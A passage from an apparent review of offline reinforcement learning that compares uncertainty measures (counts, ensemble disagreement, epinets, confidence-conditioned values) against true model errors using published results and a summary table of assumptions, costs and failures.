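| 5% sample | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% of the collection | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

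With a fixed δ, CCVL scored about the same as conservative Q-learning, which has a similar objective without the count-based weight. This suggests the weight made little difference by itself. Adapting δ helped most on the third dataset, which contains the early, less skilled play. An ensemble that also adapted during play scored 75.3 there, within CCVL's 95 per cent confidence interval of 69.1 to 87.2. Some other intervals in the published table do not contain their own scores, so they are of little use for comparison.

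In a smaller test on an 8×8 grid, moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time during data collection but 15 per cent during evaluation, which made short, risky routes more attractive. CCVL became less cautious over ten attempts, while conservative Q-learning with a large penalty kept to a longer route. CCVL's advantage came from adjusting to a change in the environment that could not be detected by counting the old records.

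### Do the scores match the real errors?

A direct test of a program's uncertainty estimates compares the estimate at each state-action pair with the learned model's actual error there. A high final score does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a badly calibrated penalty can still discourage bad actions.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of this kind. They computed six uncertainty scores from ensembles of transition models and compared them with the squared error of the predicted next state. One test trained the models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on others from the same robot. The other test was harder:

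1. Train policies inside the learned model without any penalty.
2. Select the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most.
3. Generate trajectories with these policies in the model.
4. Load each simulated state and action into the real simulator and record the true next state.

The table shows Spearman rank correlations between three of the scores and the true error. A value of 1 means the score ranks all the errors correctly, and 0 means it has no tendency to do so. "Exploiting policies" refers to the harder test.

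| Score | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The best scores were informative but far from perfect. On HalfCheetah they were weaker for policies that exploited the model's errors, which are the policies a penalty is most needed to stop. The ensemble standard deviation in this study combines the models' disagreement with the noise each model predicts, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

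Lu and colleagues also tested how well the scores identified unusual steps. The ensemble standard deviation ranked a step from the tenth with the largest errors above a step from the rest 90 per cent of the time. For the tenth of steps farthest from any recorded pair, it did so 79 per cent of the time. It therefore tracked the model's error better than it tracked distance from the data, which is closer to what a count of neighbours measures. The model predicted some simulated steps accurately even though they were far from the records.

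A correct ranking does not determine how fast a penalty should shrink. The ensemble's variance and standard deviation rank state-action pairs identically, but in Lu and colleagues' tuning experiments the variance never gave high scores on Hopper, while it brought clear gains on HalfCheetah. Penalties proportional to 1/n and 1/√n also rank pairs identically but subtract different amounts.

Ni and colleagues measured disagreement among 100 transition models at the state-action pairs recorded in each dataset. Most datasets had a long tail of pairs with disagreement far above average. They attributed this to some pairs being visited more often than others, but did not compare disagreement with any count. Exact counts cannot explain the differences because nearly all of them are 1 in these continuous tasks, but a count of similar pairs might.

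On one HalfCheetah dataset, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and the error that built up over 200 simulated runs. This doesn't show that disagreement predicts the error of individual steps equally well, because both may increase simply as a run gets longer.

Larger ensembles gave better policies. On the main running tasks, the average score was 65.9 with five models, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. The researchers chose the other settings for 100 models, which may have disadvantaged the smaller ensembles. Training all 100 models on one HalfCheetah dataset took six hours on one GPU.

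Neither Lu and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues tested how well a count predicts the same errors. Researchers could compare the measures directly in a small grid, where they could calculate the exact count, the ensemble's disagreement and the true error for every state-action pair. The results would not establish which measure works best for robots.

### Assumptions, costs and failures

The speeds in the table are from Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments and are relative to training a single network.

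| Measure | What it assumes | Cost | Unseen pairs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | Records of a pair are interchangeable, and other pairs add no information | One pass through the data | All get the maximum penalty | Continuous spaces, where pairs hardly ever repeat |
| Approximate count | Pairs with the same code behave alike | A grid or trained encoder, plus a table of counts | Low penalty if they share a common code | Codes that merge pairs with different outcomes |
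| Covariance | Rewards and transitions are linear in known features | Storing and inverting a d × d matrix | Low penalty if the data determine the effects of their features | Curved effects, missing features |
| Ensemble disagreement | Networks disagree where data are lacking | 64% of normal speed with 4 networks, 11% with 64 | Depends on how the networks extrapolate | Errors common to all networks, shared targets |
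| Epinet | The prior and the added noise are realistic | One network with a random input | Spread depends largely on the fixed random component | A poor prior, or estimates that collapse to one value |
| Confidence-conditioned values | State counts are accurate, and observations during use reveal the right level | Similar to training an ensemble | Training lowers their values if the policy proposes them | Uses where the first attempts must already be safe |
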